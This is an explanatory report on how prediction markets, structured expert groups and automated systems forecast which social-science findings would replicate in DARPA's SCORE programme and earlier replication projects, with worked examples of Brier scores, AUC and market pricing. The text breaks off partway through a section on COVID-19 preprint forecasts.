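# How well people and algorithms predicted replication outcomes in DARPA's SCORE programme

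## What did SCORE ask people and machines to predict, and how were the predictions judged?

Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE) was a research programme that ran from 2019 to 2022 under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the United States Department of Defense. Its main results appeared in April 2026. SCORE teams took statistical findings from published papers in the social and behavioural sciences and had people and computer programs estimate how likely each finding was to hold up in a new test. Other researchers then ran new tests of some of the findings.

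The forecast for each finding was a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that gives the estimated probability of a successful retest. According to DARPA's *SCORE* page, the Department of Defense uses social science to design plans, guide investments and model how societies behave, but the findings it relies on vary greatly in whether independent researchers can obtain them again. DARPA therefore wanted automated tools that could score claims and explain the scores at least as reliably as the best human experts. The need for a human benchmark helps to explain why a programme about algorithms also paid for two large human forecasting efforts.

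Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes two teams that collected human predictions and three that built automated systems. The repliCATS project, led by Fiona Fidler at the University of Melbourne, used structured group discussion. Replication Markets, led by Charles Twardy at the contractor Amentum, used prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a claim holds up and the price serves as a probability. The automated systems were Synthetic Markets at Pennsylvania State University, where bots do the trading; MACROSCORE at the University of Southern California; and A+ at the company TwoSix Technologies. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research practices, chose the claims and coordinated the retests. It joined in February 2019 under a three-year agreement worth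 up to about $7.6 million, according to Center for Open Science's *Can machines determine the credibility of research claims?* (2019).

SCORE gathered evidence on replication, reproduction and robustness, but only replication matters for the forecasts. A replication tests the same claim with data independent of the original study, whether newly collected or already existing. A reproduction repeats the original analysis on the original data. A robustness check runs a different but reasonable analysis on the original data.

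### From 3,900 papers to 164

Researchers could not replicate every claim that the forecasters might score, so the accuracy figures depend on which claims they replicated. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) describes the selection, and the supplement to the accepted manuscript gives the details.

The team started with 27,407 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals. They drew 3,900 by stratified random sampling, which kept journals and publication years in proportion, and extracted claims from each paper for the forecasters to assess. They then narrowed the sample to 1,500 papers eligible for replication by keeping a random 600 of the 3,000 papers from the programme's first phase and all 900 from the second. Selection up to this point was random, and the mix of disciplines barely changed.

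After that, feasibility determined which papers were replicated. Researchers started replications of 198 papers, meaning they opened a draft preregistration (a design and analysis plan filed before the study). They completed replications of 164, about 4% of the original 3,900. Those 164 papers yielded 274 claims because some contributed several.

Chance played little part in which of the 1,500 papers ended up among the 198. The coordinators circulated lists of studies, and volunteers signed up for those that suited their expertise, equipment and access to participants. In the supplement, Tyner and colleagues report that 380 of the 600 first-phase papers never found a team. Looking back, they judged that 181 of the 380 could plausibly have had a replication if the project had had more capacity. The rest were harder to replicate because, for example, they studied prisoners, followed people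 over years, or concerned events that happened only once. In the second phase, with time short, experienced collaborators picked 25 papers that they thought they could finish, and finished all of them.

Psychology gained most from this. It made up 24.4% of the sampled papers and 35.4% of the completed ones.

| Discipline | Share of 3,900 sampled papers | Share of 164 replicated papers | Papers that replicated (weighted) |
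|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 19.6% | 22.0% | 47.2% |
| Economics | 17.3% | 14.6% | 42.5% |
| Education | 11.4% | 7.9% | 63.1% |
| Political science | 14.1% | 9.1% | 52.0% |
| Psychology | 24.4% | 35.4% | 49.0% |
| Sociology | 13.2% | 11.0% | 51.1% |

The shift in disciplines probably did not distort the overall result much. Weighting the six replication rates by each discipline's share of the 3,900 papers gives 49.8%, close to the 49.3% that Tyner and colleagues found. The differences between disciplines could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76), and the 63.1% for education is based on 13 papers. Knowing only a paper's field would have helped a forecaster very little.

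Selection within a discipline is harder to rule out. Replications of cheap, quick studies were easier to carry out than replications of expensive ones, and Tyner and colleagues point out that there are reasons to expect costly research to be more replicable, less replicable or about the same. Two small checks are mildly reassuring. The hand-picked papers of the second phase replicated at nearly the same rate (48.0%) as those of the first (49.5%). The team also left out 19 claims, mostly because the replication had too small a sample. Two of these were null results in the original paper and did not belong in the data. Five of the other 17 replicated, and including all 17 would lower the claim-level rate only from 55% to about 54%.

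SCORE covered only positive results that were backed by a statistical test on data about people or their organisations and published in fairly prominent journals. It excluded null results and qualitative research. A forecaster who did well on SCORE's claims has therefore shown skill on significant findings from well-known journals, but perhaps not on other kinds of claims.

### What counted as a successful replication

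By the main criterion, a replication succeeds if its result is statistically significant (p below 0.05) and shows the same pattern as the original. On that criterion, 151 of 274 claims replicated (55.1%, 95% confidence interval 49.2% to 60.9%). Counted by paper, 80.8 of 164 replicated (49.3%, interval 43.8% to 54.7%).

The total of 80.8 isn't a whole number because each paper's claims were weighted to add up to one. If a paper had three claims in the study, each counted for a third, so a paper with one success out of three added 0.33 to the total. The rates by claim and by paper differ because papers with many claims in the study tended to do better than papers with one, and they carry more weight when every claim counts equally. Which rate to use depends on whether a test of forecasts treats claims or papers as its unit. A comparison that uses one unit for accuracy and the other for the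 base rate (the share of tested claims that replicated) will be off by several points.

The choice of criterion matters far more. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. The highest rate came from a meta-analysis that pools the original and replication data and checks whether the combined effect is significant. Every original study was positive, so half of the evidence is favourable before the replication starts. The lowest rate came from requiring the original effect to fall inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, which is a demanding test when the replication is large and its interval narrow.

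The study's medians show how the same replication can pass one test and fail another. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the originals and 0.10 in the replications, and the median replication had a sample of 545. A correlation of 0.10 in a sample of that size has a confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.18. The interval excludes zero, so the replication succeeds on significance, but it also excludes 0.25, so the replication fails on the interval criterion. Interval criteria also count a replication as a failure when its effect is much larger than the original, though few readers would count that against the claim.

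The 13 percentages differ partly because they do not all describe the same set of papers. Not every criterion suits every statistical method, and some could be applied to only about two thirds of the papers. Significance with the same pattern was the only criterion that worked for all of them. It also closely matched the researchers' subjective verdicts on whether a finding had replicated, with a correlation of 0.98. This makes it a sensible target for forecasts, though a forecaster who thought "replicate" meant "find an effect of similar size" would have been right to give lower numbers.

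A replication can fail even when the original claim is true, because it may miss a real effect by chance, differ from the original in a way that matters, or contain a mistake. Tyner and colleagues tried to limit these risks with large samples and peer review before data collection. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one first published. But published effects tend to be too large, because selecting only significant results favours studies whose estimates happened to come out high. A careful repeat will therefore find a smaller effect on average. If the true correlation were 0.10, about 35% of replications with 545 observations would fail to reach significance.

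A successful replication does not prove that the original finding is true, because both studies can share a confound or a faulty measure and reach the same wrong conclusion. Forecasters had to predict the outcome of one particular replication, which depends partly on chance, so none could have reached perfect accuracy except by luck.

### How to score a probability

Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a 0.7 chance of replicating, and it does. The forecast can be scored in several ways, and these can rank the same forecasters differently.

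Classification accuracy, the simplest measure, is the share of predictions that were correct. A score above 0.5 counts as a prediction that the claim will replicate, and a score below 0.5 as a prediction that it will not. This discards much of the information in the scores, since 0.51 and 0.99 count as the same forecast.

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, or how well the scores rank claims that replicated above claims that failed. If every claim that replicated is paired with every claim that failed, AUC is the share of pairs in which the replicated claim had the higher score, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Only the order of the scores matters, so a forecaster who is far too optimistic about every claim can still have a high AUC.

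The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09 if the claim replicates and 0.49 if it does not.

To see what lies behind a Brier score, sort the claims into groups that received the same forecast. The score then splits into three parts:

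Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate. It depends on the claims and is the same for every forecaster. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's forecast and the share of that group that replicated, averaged over all claims. If 70% of the claims given 0.7 replicate, that group adds nothing to the error. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's replication share and the base rate, averaged in the same way. It is large when the forecaster separates claims that mostly replicate from claims that mostly do not. Real forecasts take many values, so analysts group them into ranges, and the equation then holds only approximately.

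An invented example with five claims shows how the measures can give different results. Claims 1 to 3 replicate and claims 4 and 5 fail. Ana is cautious, Ben is certain about every claim, and a third forecaster knows only the base rate and gives each claim a probability of 0.6.

| | Outcome | Ana | Ben | Base rate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | Replicated | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Claim 2 | Replicated | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
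| Claim 3 | Replicated | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Claim 4 | Failed | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Claim 5 | Failed | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| **Accuracy** | | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| **AUC** | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Ana and Ben are both wrong about claim 4 and right about the rest, so they tie on accuracy. They also rank the claims identically, so they tie on AUC. Their Brier scores differ only because of calibration. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both. Both put claims 1 to 4, of which 75% replicated, in one group and claim 5, which did not replicate, in another, so both have a resolution of 0.09. Ana predicted 0.7 for the first group and 0.2 for claim 5, which gives her a calibration error of 0.01. Ben predicted 1.0 for the first group, and his calibration error is 0.05. The Brier score is uncertainty plus calibration error minus resolution, which is 0.24 + 0.01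 − 0.09 = 0.16 for Ana and 0.24 + 0.05 − 0.09 = 0.20 for Ben.

If Ana halves all her forecasts, to 0.35 and 0.1, her AUC stays at 0.75 because their order has not changed. But her accuracy drops to 40%, and her Brier score rises to 0.28, worse than that of the forecaster who knew only the base rate. A tool like this would still be useful for deciding which papers to check first, but using its forecasts as probabilities would do harm.

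The forecaster in the last column, who gives every claim the base rate *b*, is the baseline for everything that follows. This forecaster has perfect calibration and no resolution, and so has a Brier score of exactly *b*(1 − *b*). At SCORE's base rates this is 0.250 by paper and 0.247 by claim, practically the same as the 0.25 earned by predicting 0.5 for every claim. A Brier score of 0.24 on these claims therefore means almost no skill.

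The scores to beat change when the share of claims that replicate isn't 50%. If 65% of the claims in a test replicate, then always predicting "will replicate" is right 65% of the time, and a constant forecast of 0.65 has a Brier score of about 0.23. An accuracy of 65% therefore shows no skill on this set, though it would if half the claims replicated. This matters when comparing results, because the human forecasts were tested on 37 replications and the Center for Open Science's later public contest used its own test sets.

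Luck also affects measured accuracy more when the set of claims is small. A forecaster whose true accuracy is 70% would usually score between about 55% and 85% on 37 claims, and between roughly 65% and 75% on 274.

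## How accurate were surveys and prediction markets in other replication projects?

The first replication market opened in November 2012, several years before SCORE began. Researchers bet on psychology studies that other teams were about to repeat, and *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) reports the results. Three more replication projects then ran their own surveys and markets. Together the four projects cover 103 findings.

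### How a replication market sets a price

A contract in these markets pays one token if a finding replicates and nothing if it fails. A trader who thinks the finding has a 70% chance of replicating expects to profit by buying below 0.70 tokens or betting against the finding above that price. The organisers gave each trader a stake worth $50 or $100 and later paid out the winnings in money.

With only a few dozen people trading on each finding, a buyer could wait a long time for a seller. The organisers therefore used an automated market maker, a program that takes the other side of every trade and sets the price by a logarithmic scoring rule. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, give the formula:

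*p* = e^(*s*/*b*) / (e^(*s*/*b*) + 1)

Here *p* is the price, and *s* is the number of contracts sold on the finding replicating minus the number sold on it not replicating. The constant *b* controls how far each trade moves the price. Before anyone trades, *s* is 0 and the price is 0.50.

Holzmeister's market set *b* at 100. Suppose a trader there spends ten tokens on a finding priced at 0.50. The price rises to about 0.55 as she buys, so she gets about 19.1 contracts at an average of 0.52 each. She collects 19.1 tokens, a profit of 9.1, if the finding replicates, and loses her ten if it doesn't. If she believes the chance of replication is 70%, she can expect to gain by buying more until the price reaches 0.70. That would take about 51 tokens in all, half of her budget for 41 findings, so it usually takes several people to move a price that far.

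Under this rule, a trader who moves the price from 0.50 to *q* gains 100 × ln(*q*/0.50) tokens if the finding replicates and 100 × ln((1 − *q*)/0.50) if it fails, where a negative number is a loss. Her expected gain is largest when *q* equals her own probability that the finding will replicate, so researchers read the closing price as the crowd's probability. This reading is approximate because traders run out of tokens and those who bet more have more influence on the price.

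### The four projects pooled

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined the data from all four projects, which came to 7,850 trades and 7,380 survey answers. Participants first estimated the probability that each finding would replicate in a survey, and the researchers averaged their answers. The same participants then traded for about two weeks, with access to the original papers and the replication plans.

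The Reproducibility Project: Psychology repeated studies from three psychology journals, and the Experimental Economics Replication Project did the same for two economics journals. Many Labs 2 ran classic and newer psychology experiments at many sites. The Social Science Replication Project repeated experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. The table also gives the score someone would get if they knew only each project's base rate and always guessed the more common outcome.

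| Project | Findings | Replicated | Base-rate guess right | Market right | Survey right | Mean price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 40 | 15 (38%) | 25 | 28 | 23 | 0.56 |
| Economics | 18 | 11 (61%) | 11 | 11 | 11 | 0.75 |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 13 | 18 | 16 | 0.64 |
| Social science | 21 | 13 (62%) | 13 | 18 | 18 | 0.63 |
| **All** | **103** | **50 (49%)** | **62** | **75** | **68** | **0.63** |

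The markets were right on 75 findings (73%) and the surveys on 68 (66%). (The paper's table gives totals of 76 correct market predictions and 51 replications, but its rows add up to 75 and 50.) Always predicting failure would have been right on 53 (51%), and always predicting the more common outcome in each project would have been right on 62 (60%). The surveys look weak against that second baseline. In the psychology project they did worse than predicting that every finding would fail, and in the economics project neither surveys nor markets beat predicting that every finding would replicate.

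Markets got seven more findings right than surveys, a gap too small to settle which is better. Gordon and colleagues reported p = 0.29 for the difference, but their test treats the two sets of forecasts as if they concerned different findings. Their counts imply that the market and survey forecasts fell on opposite sides of 0.5 for only 11 findings, and that the market was right on nine of those. A test on the 11 alone gives p of about 0.07, which is still not significant.

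The markets clearly beat the surveys on another measure, mean absolute error, which is the average distance between forecast and outcome. Their error was 0.384, against 0.423 for the surveys (p < 0.001). A constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.5. But absolute error favours exaggerated forecasts. If a finding has a 70% chance of replicating, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 1.0 has one of only 0.30. Market prices were further from 0.5 than survey averages were, and that alone would lower their error. When Gordon and colleagues rounded each survey answer to yes or no and used the share of yes votes as the forecast, the survey's error fell to 0.39, which removed most of the markets' advantage.

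Survey averages and market prices largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Their correlations with replication outcomes were also similar, at 0.56 for surveys and 0.58 for markets. These data give little sign that markets draw out information people don't reveal in a questionnaire, a benefit that might justify their cost.

Accuracy varied more between projects than between surveys and markets. The rank correlation between market price and replication outcome ranged from 0.30 in economics to 0.84 in the *Science* and *Nature* project. Some fields may be easier to forecast. The *Science* and *Nature* replications also had unusually large samples, which reduces the role of chance in the outcome, but Many Labs 2 had large samples too and its markets were less accurate.

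### Prices were too high

The average market price was 0.627, which amounts to a forecast that about 63% of the findings would replicate, but 49% did. Forecasters overestimated the replication rate by about 14 percentage points in the markets and 12 in the surveys, and both gaps are statistically significant in the pooled data.

In the psychology project, Dreber and colleagues regressed outcomes on market prices and found a slope of 0.995 and an intercept of −0.167. Good calibration requires a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The intercept was not significantly different from 0, and they concluded that the prices gave good estimates of the probability of replication. Taken at face value, though, their regression line gives a finding priced at 0.70 a 53% chance of replicating. The project alone was too small to show that prices were too high.

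How much did the optimism cost? Gordon and colleagues don't report Brier scores, but one can work them out roughly from the averages, spreads and correlations that they do report:

Brier score = (mean forecast − base rate)² + variance of forecasts + variance of outcomes − 2 × covariance

For the markets this is 0.020 + 0.044 + 0.250 − 0.122, or about 0.19. The same sum for the surveys is about 0.21, and a forecaster who knew only the base rate would have scored 0.25. Subtracting 14 points from every price would remove only the first term, lowering the markets' score by 0.02 to about 0.17. That is a useful gain compared with the 0.06 by which the markets beat the base rate, but it is only available in hindsight, since nobody knew the base rate when the markets closed. The right correction also varied between projects. The overestimate was 18 points in psychology, 14 in economics, 19 in Many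 Labs 2 and under 2 in the *Science* and *Nature* project.

The markets' optimism also shows in their two kinds of error. Of the 31 findings that the markets priced below 0.5, 28 failed to replicate, while only 47 of the 72 that they priced at 0.5 or above replicated. A low price was thus a fairly dependable warning, but about a third of the findings with higher prices failed. This pattern would appear even if researchers were no better at spotting weak findings than solid ones. A crowd that is generally too optimistic will price a finding below 0.5 only if it looks very weak, and most such findings will fail.

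Some failed replications may have missed real effects, in which case the forecasts were less optimistic than they look. Gordon and colleagues raise this possibility about the psychology and economics projects, which gave each replication about a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Replications usually find smaller effects. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016), which reports the economics project, found that the replicated effects averaged 66% of the size of the originals. If a true effect is 66% as large as the published one, a replication with 90% power to detect the published effect has about a 57% chance of reaching significance.

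The *Science* and *Nature* project guarded against missing effects that were smaller than first reported. If a first round of data failed to show the effect, the team collected more until it had 90% power to detect an effect half the original size. Forecasters barely overestimated the replication rate in that project. Low power explains the Many Labs 2 result less well, because that project had large samples and still had the biggest overestimate of the four. However, it also required a much smaller p-value for success, which would have lowered its replication rate. The forecasters knew the planned power of the replications, so they could have allowed for smaller effects, but on average they didn't allow enough.

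### What do forecasters add to the p-value?

The p-value in the original paper can also be used to forecast replication, with far less work than a survey or market. Gordon and colleagues found that about 74% of findings with an original p-value of at most 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of those with a higher one. That fits the inflation of published effects, which is worst among results that only just reach significance.

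Predicting that a finding will replicate if its p-value is at most 0.005 is about as accurate as the markets. The percentages and the correlation in the paper are consistent with 34 of 46 findings replicating in the low-p group and 16 of 57 in the other. With those counts, the rule would be right on 75 of 103 findings, the same as the markets. The blog Replication Index, in *Predicting Replication Outcomes*, sorted the p-values slightly differently and counted 74 correct predictions.

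The traders seem to have done more than read off p-values, even though the totals were equal. When Replication Index put the market's prediction and the p-value rule into one regression, each improved the forecast with the other held fixed. The two also made different mistakes. The market was right in 90% of its predictions of failure and 65% of its predictions of success, compared with 72% and 71% for the rule.

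The rule and the market both look less impressive when the blog's results are split by field. On the 54 social psychology findings, the rule was right on 44 and the market on 41, compared with 36 for always predicting failure. On the other 49 findings, the rule was right on 30 and the market on 34, compared with 32 for always predicting success. These groups are small, but part of the pooled accuracy evidently comes from distinguishing social psychology, which had a low replication rate, from fields with higher rates.

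Traders also seem to have overlooked evidence beyond the original paper. Replication Index gives the example of a 1991 experiment in which the order of questions about marriage and life satisfaction changed people's answers. The market put its chance of replicating at 72%, but the experiment failed to replicate. A 2005 meta-analysis had already found the effect to be much smaller than the experiment suggested.

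### Later markets

Holzmeister's market tested a practical use for these forecasts, choosing studies worth repeating. In 2021, 162 researchers traded on 41 online experiments published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They knew the organisers would replicate the 12 studies with the highest closing prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two picked at random from the rest. The random picks gave people a reason to trade honestly on mid-priced studies, and contracts on the randomly picked studies paid 8.5 tokens each to offset the small chance of selection.

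Ten of the 12 high-priced studies replicated (83%), as did four of the 12 low-priced ones (33%). The average prices were 86.6% and 29.6% respectively, so the market was well calibrated at both ends, although the replication rates are very uncertain with only 12 studies in each group. If a high price counts as a prediction of success and a low price as a prediction of failure, the market was right about 18 of the 24 studies. Always predicting success would have been right about 14.

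This test was easy in one respect, because it left out nearly all the studies with mid-range prices, on which forecasters do worst. Based on simulations from the pooled data, Holzmeister and colleagues expected a correlation of about 0.67 between price and outcome, but they found 0.505. The correlation for the survey was 0.476. Of the 26 studies, 54% replicated, while the average price was 58.5%, an overestimate of only about five points. The replications had 90% power to detect an effect two thirds of the original size, so the small overestimate is consistent with the idea that forecasters look less optimistic when replications are larger.

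Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*. In 2019 and 2020, students at the University of Hong Kong repeated 28 well-known experiments in social psychology and decision making. Sixteen replicated (57%), compared with forecasts of 70% from the markets and 65% from the survey. Each method predicted 18 outcomes correctly (64%), two more than if it had always predicted success.

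The markets' Brier score was 0.22 and the survey's was 0.24. Predicting the base rate for every study would have scored 0.245, so the survey was barely more accurate than that. Market prices correlated with outcomes at 0.43 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.69) and survey averages at 0.26 (−0.12 to 0.58). The researchers had not preregistered their analysis. Eight of the studies counted as replicated only if a number of results fixed in advance held up, which made them more complicated to forecast than the findings in the earlier projects. Adding the 28 studies to the pooled 103 lowers the markets' overall accuracy only from 73% to 71%.

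In both later studies, markets had a smaller absolute error than surveys (0.353 against 0.421 in the first study, 0.40 against 0.46 in the second), but their Brier scores were only slightly better, and the difference was not significant in either study. This is what one would expect if trading mainly makes forecasts more extreme. The surveys may also have been more accurate than they would have been without a market. Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that the survey came before the market in all these studies, and they cannot rule out that this arrangement improved the survey forecasts.

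### Two poor results

*Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* (Viganola, Buckles and colleagues, 2021) covered new hypotheses rather than replications. In this study from DARPA's Next Generation Social Science programme, 39 researchers traded on whether 22 hypotheses about what makes groups innovate would be supported when another team tested them in an online game. A hypothesis counted as supported if the data were at least ten times as likely under it as under a specified alternative, and six met that standard. The markets and the survey were each right on 11 of the 22, fewer than the 16 that someone would have got right by always predicting "not supported".

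The forecasts listed by Viganola and colleagues suggest that the market was inaccurate mainly because forecasters were too optimistic. The average price was 0.58, while the share of hypotheses supported was 0.27. The prices had a Brier score of about 0.27, worse than forecasting 0.5 for every hypothesis. They ranked the hypotheses somewhat better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.70, but with only six successes that could easily be luck, and the rank correlation of 0.31 was not significant (p = 0.17). Forecasters also had no original p-values to go on, since nobody had run these tests before, which may be why they did so much worse than similar crowds in the replication projects.

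Cancer researchers made the least accurate forecasts. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) surveyed 138 experts about mouse experiments that a replication project was repeating. On average, the experts gave a 75% probability that a replication would again find a significant effect, but none of the five replications with results did. The experts' forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.55, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

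The five failures don't show whether the experts could tell good studies from bad, because there were no successes to compare them with. They also don't show whether the original findings were wrong, since critics questioned how faithfully the project followed the original methods and two of the replications were too ambiguous to interpret. Still, the experts were forecasting these particular replications, and if technical problems were likely, they did not foresee them.

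Knowing the subject did not help either. The cancer researchers' Brier scores were, if anything, worse on studies close to their own work (0.61) than on the others (0.52), though researchers with a stronger citation record did better. Similarly, in psychology, Dreber and colleagues found that giving more weight to survey answers from people who rated themselves expert on a study reduced the number of correct predictions from 23 of 40 to 20.

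## How accurate were SCORE's human forecasters?

Two SCORE teams, Replication Markets and repliCATS, estimated the chance of replication for the same 3,000 claims. When researchers checked the forecasts against 37 replications, both teams did better than chance and about as well as the crowds in earlier projects. Both methods did worse in a separate test on COVID-19 research.

### Two ways to score 3,000 claims

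Earlier replication markets covered at most about 40 findings each, and the organisers tried to replicate most of them. SCORE needed forecasts for thousands of claims, few of which would be tested by replication. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) describes Replication Markets' plan, which split the work into monthly rounds of about 300 claims from mid-2019 to mid-2020. Forecasters answered a survey and then traded. The team expected replications of about 5% of the claims.

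The organisers hoped for 500 forecasters and offered more than $100,000 in prizes, according to *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019). By August 2019, 478 people had signed up. Of the 226 who completed the first survey, 80% worked in academia and 34% had taken part in a replication. More than half were interested in psychology and 44% in economics.

It was hard to reward forecasts on claims that nobody would try to replicate. Contracts could pay out only if a replication was attempted. Traders could still expect to profit by moving a price towards what they believed, but if a claim had a 5% chance of a replication attempt, the expected profit was a twentieth of the usual amount. They also had reason to concentrate on cheap, quick studies, which people were more likely to try to replicate.

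The team scored each person's survey forecasts with a surrogate scoring rule, which doesn't need replication results. The rule uses the other participants' forecasts to build a stand-in outcome for each claim, estimates how often such stand-ins are wrong, and corrects the person's score for those errors.

Suppose the stand-in is wrong 20% of the time, both for claims that would replicate and for claims that would not. A forecast of 0.7 (squared error 0.09 for a success, 0.49 for a failure) then gets these scores, where lower is better:

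Stand-in is "replicates": (0.8 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.49) / 0.6 = −0.04

Stand-in is "fails": (0.8 × 0.49 − 0.2 × 0.09) / 0.6 = 0.62

If the claim would replicate, the forecaster gets the first score 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The average is 0.09, the same as the score from an actual replication. This works only if the estimated error rate is right. That estimate comes from the forecasts themselves, so the rule would probably miss a mistake that most participants share.

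The repliCATS project used discussion instead of trading. Its IDEA protocol is named after its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci et al., 2025) describes the procedure. Participants read the paper and give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for the chance of replication, with their reasons. They do this privately, so nobody can simply copy the most confident person in the group. They then see what the rest of their group wrote and discuss it. Each person makes a second private estimate, and the team combines these into one score.

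The simplest way to combine estimates is to average them. Another is to average their log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and convert the result back to a probability. This gives estimates near 0 or 1 more influence. Estimates of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.95 average 0.72 by the first method and 0.78 by the second. The team calculated scores for the 3,000 claims with 22 methods, according to the repliCATS project's *A SCORE of pre-prints*. *repliCATS-SCORE* (Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) describes the full dataset, which covers 4,000 claims and 38 methods.

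Wintle and colleagues' *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* also reports a pilot in which five groups of five people with relevant expertise judged 25 claims that other researchers had already tried to replicate. A pilot like this gives quick feedback on the procedure, but it is a weaker test than forecasting future replications because participants may have heard some of the results.

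### The test on 37 replications

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared both teams' forecasts with 37 replications and reports each result as a median and a range. The last row of the table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of claims.

| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
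| AUC | 0.76 (0.72 to 0.82) | 0.76 (0.68 to 0.81) |
| Classification accuracy | 73% (68% to 76%) | 68% (59% to 78%) |
| Correct out of 37 | 27 (25 to 28) | 25 (22 to 29) |

The ranges probably cover different ways of turning the same answers into a forecast. These would be the aggregation methods for repliCATS, and the market price and several summaries of the survey for Replication Markets. If so, the choice of method changed the repliCATS result by up to seven claims, while the two teams' medians differ by only two.

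The confidence intervals are much wider than these ranges. For 27 correct out of 37, the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 85%, and for 25 correct it runs from about 51% to 80%, so we can't tell from these data which team was better. SCORE replicated 274 claims. Researchers would need about 600 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five percentage points in accuracy between two methods, assuming their forecasts fell on opposite sides of 0.5 for a fifth of the claims.

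The evidence that both teams had some skill is stronger. If about half of the 37 claims replicated, an AUC of 0.76 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.92, which is entirely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Accuracy is harder to judge because the headline results omit how many of the 37 claims replicated. Across SCORE, 49% of papers and 55% of claims replicated, so always guessing the more common outcome would be right slightly more than half the time. Both teams did better than that. But if 37 claims were drawn at random from a pool in which 55% replicate, anywhere from 40% to 70% of them could easily replicate. If 70% did, always predicting success would have been about as accurate as either team.

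It is also unclear how typical the 37 replications are. The 3,000 claims came from SCORE's first phase, and Tyner and colleagues report completed replications of 139 papers from that phase. Mody and colleagues describe their 37 as independent and high-powered. Requiring high power would not normally exclude so many, since 86% of SCORE's replications had at least a 75% chance of detecting the original effect. Mody and colleagues may have set a stricter standard or used only replications finished by a certain date. A stricter standard would probably have helped the forecasters by reducing the role of chance.

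Neither AUC nor classification accuracy shows whether SCORE's forecasters were as over-optimistic as the earlier markets. The accuracy of 73% matches the figure for markets in Gordon and colleagues' pooled analysis, but the probabilities may not have been equally good.

Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, looked at human and machine predictions together and found correlations with replication ranging from −0.10 to 0.47, with a median of 0.23. The human forecasts' AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 if half the claims replicate and scores follow a bell curve both for claims that replicate and for those that don't. The human forecasts were therefore probably near the top of that range, unless they did worse on the claims that Abatayo and colleagues used.

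### Other accuracy figures in circulation

In its press release on SCORE, the Center for Open Science reported higher success rates of 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets "by best performing metric". The upper ends of Mody and colleagues' ranges are 78% for repliCATS and 76% for Replication Markets, so the Center probably swapped the two figures.

Each figure, whichever team it belongs to, seems to describe the variant that did best on these 37 claims. If researchers pick the best of many variants after seeing the outcomes, they are partly selecting for luck, so that variant would probably do worse on new claims. The medians are a better guide to what each method can do, but the higher figures have become the usual summary. In *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust*, Brown (2026) interviewed Brian Nosek, the executive director of the Center for Open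 Science, and gave the accuracy of human experts as 76% to 78%.

The New York Times (2026) reported that experts were right about three-quarters of the time on 132 replications. That accuracy is close to the other figures, but the number of replications is different. The Center for Open Science also used 132 SCORE claims in the first round of its later contest for computer models, so the newspaper may have combined the accuracy from one test with the sample size of another, or it may have had results from a larger test of the human forecasts. The published accounts don't show which explanation is right. The sample size matters because an accuracy of 75% on 132 claims would have a 95% interval of about 67% to 82%, much narrower than the interval for 37 claims.

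### A harder test on COVID-19 research

Marcoci and colleagues tested both approaches on 100 claims about human behaviour in the pandemic, taken from preprints (papers posted online before peer review) that appeared between March and May 2020. Replication teams completed 35 studies, of which 29 had enough statistical power to include. Nineteen of the 29 replicated (66%).

Two groups used the IDEA protocol. The 98 experienced participants were mainly graduate students and researchers, and the 88 beginners were undergraduates at a US university. After discussion, the experienced participants classified 61% of the claims correctly and the beginners 69%. Answering "will replicate" for every claim would have been correct for 66% of them.

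Those percentages are averages over individuals. The table gives the results for combined forecasts and for a separate team's survey and prediction market on the same claims.

| Forecast | Average forecast | Correct | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced groups | 0.65 | 64% | 0.25 |
| Beginner groups | 0.69 | 66% | 0.18 |
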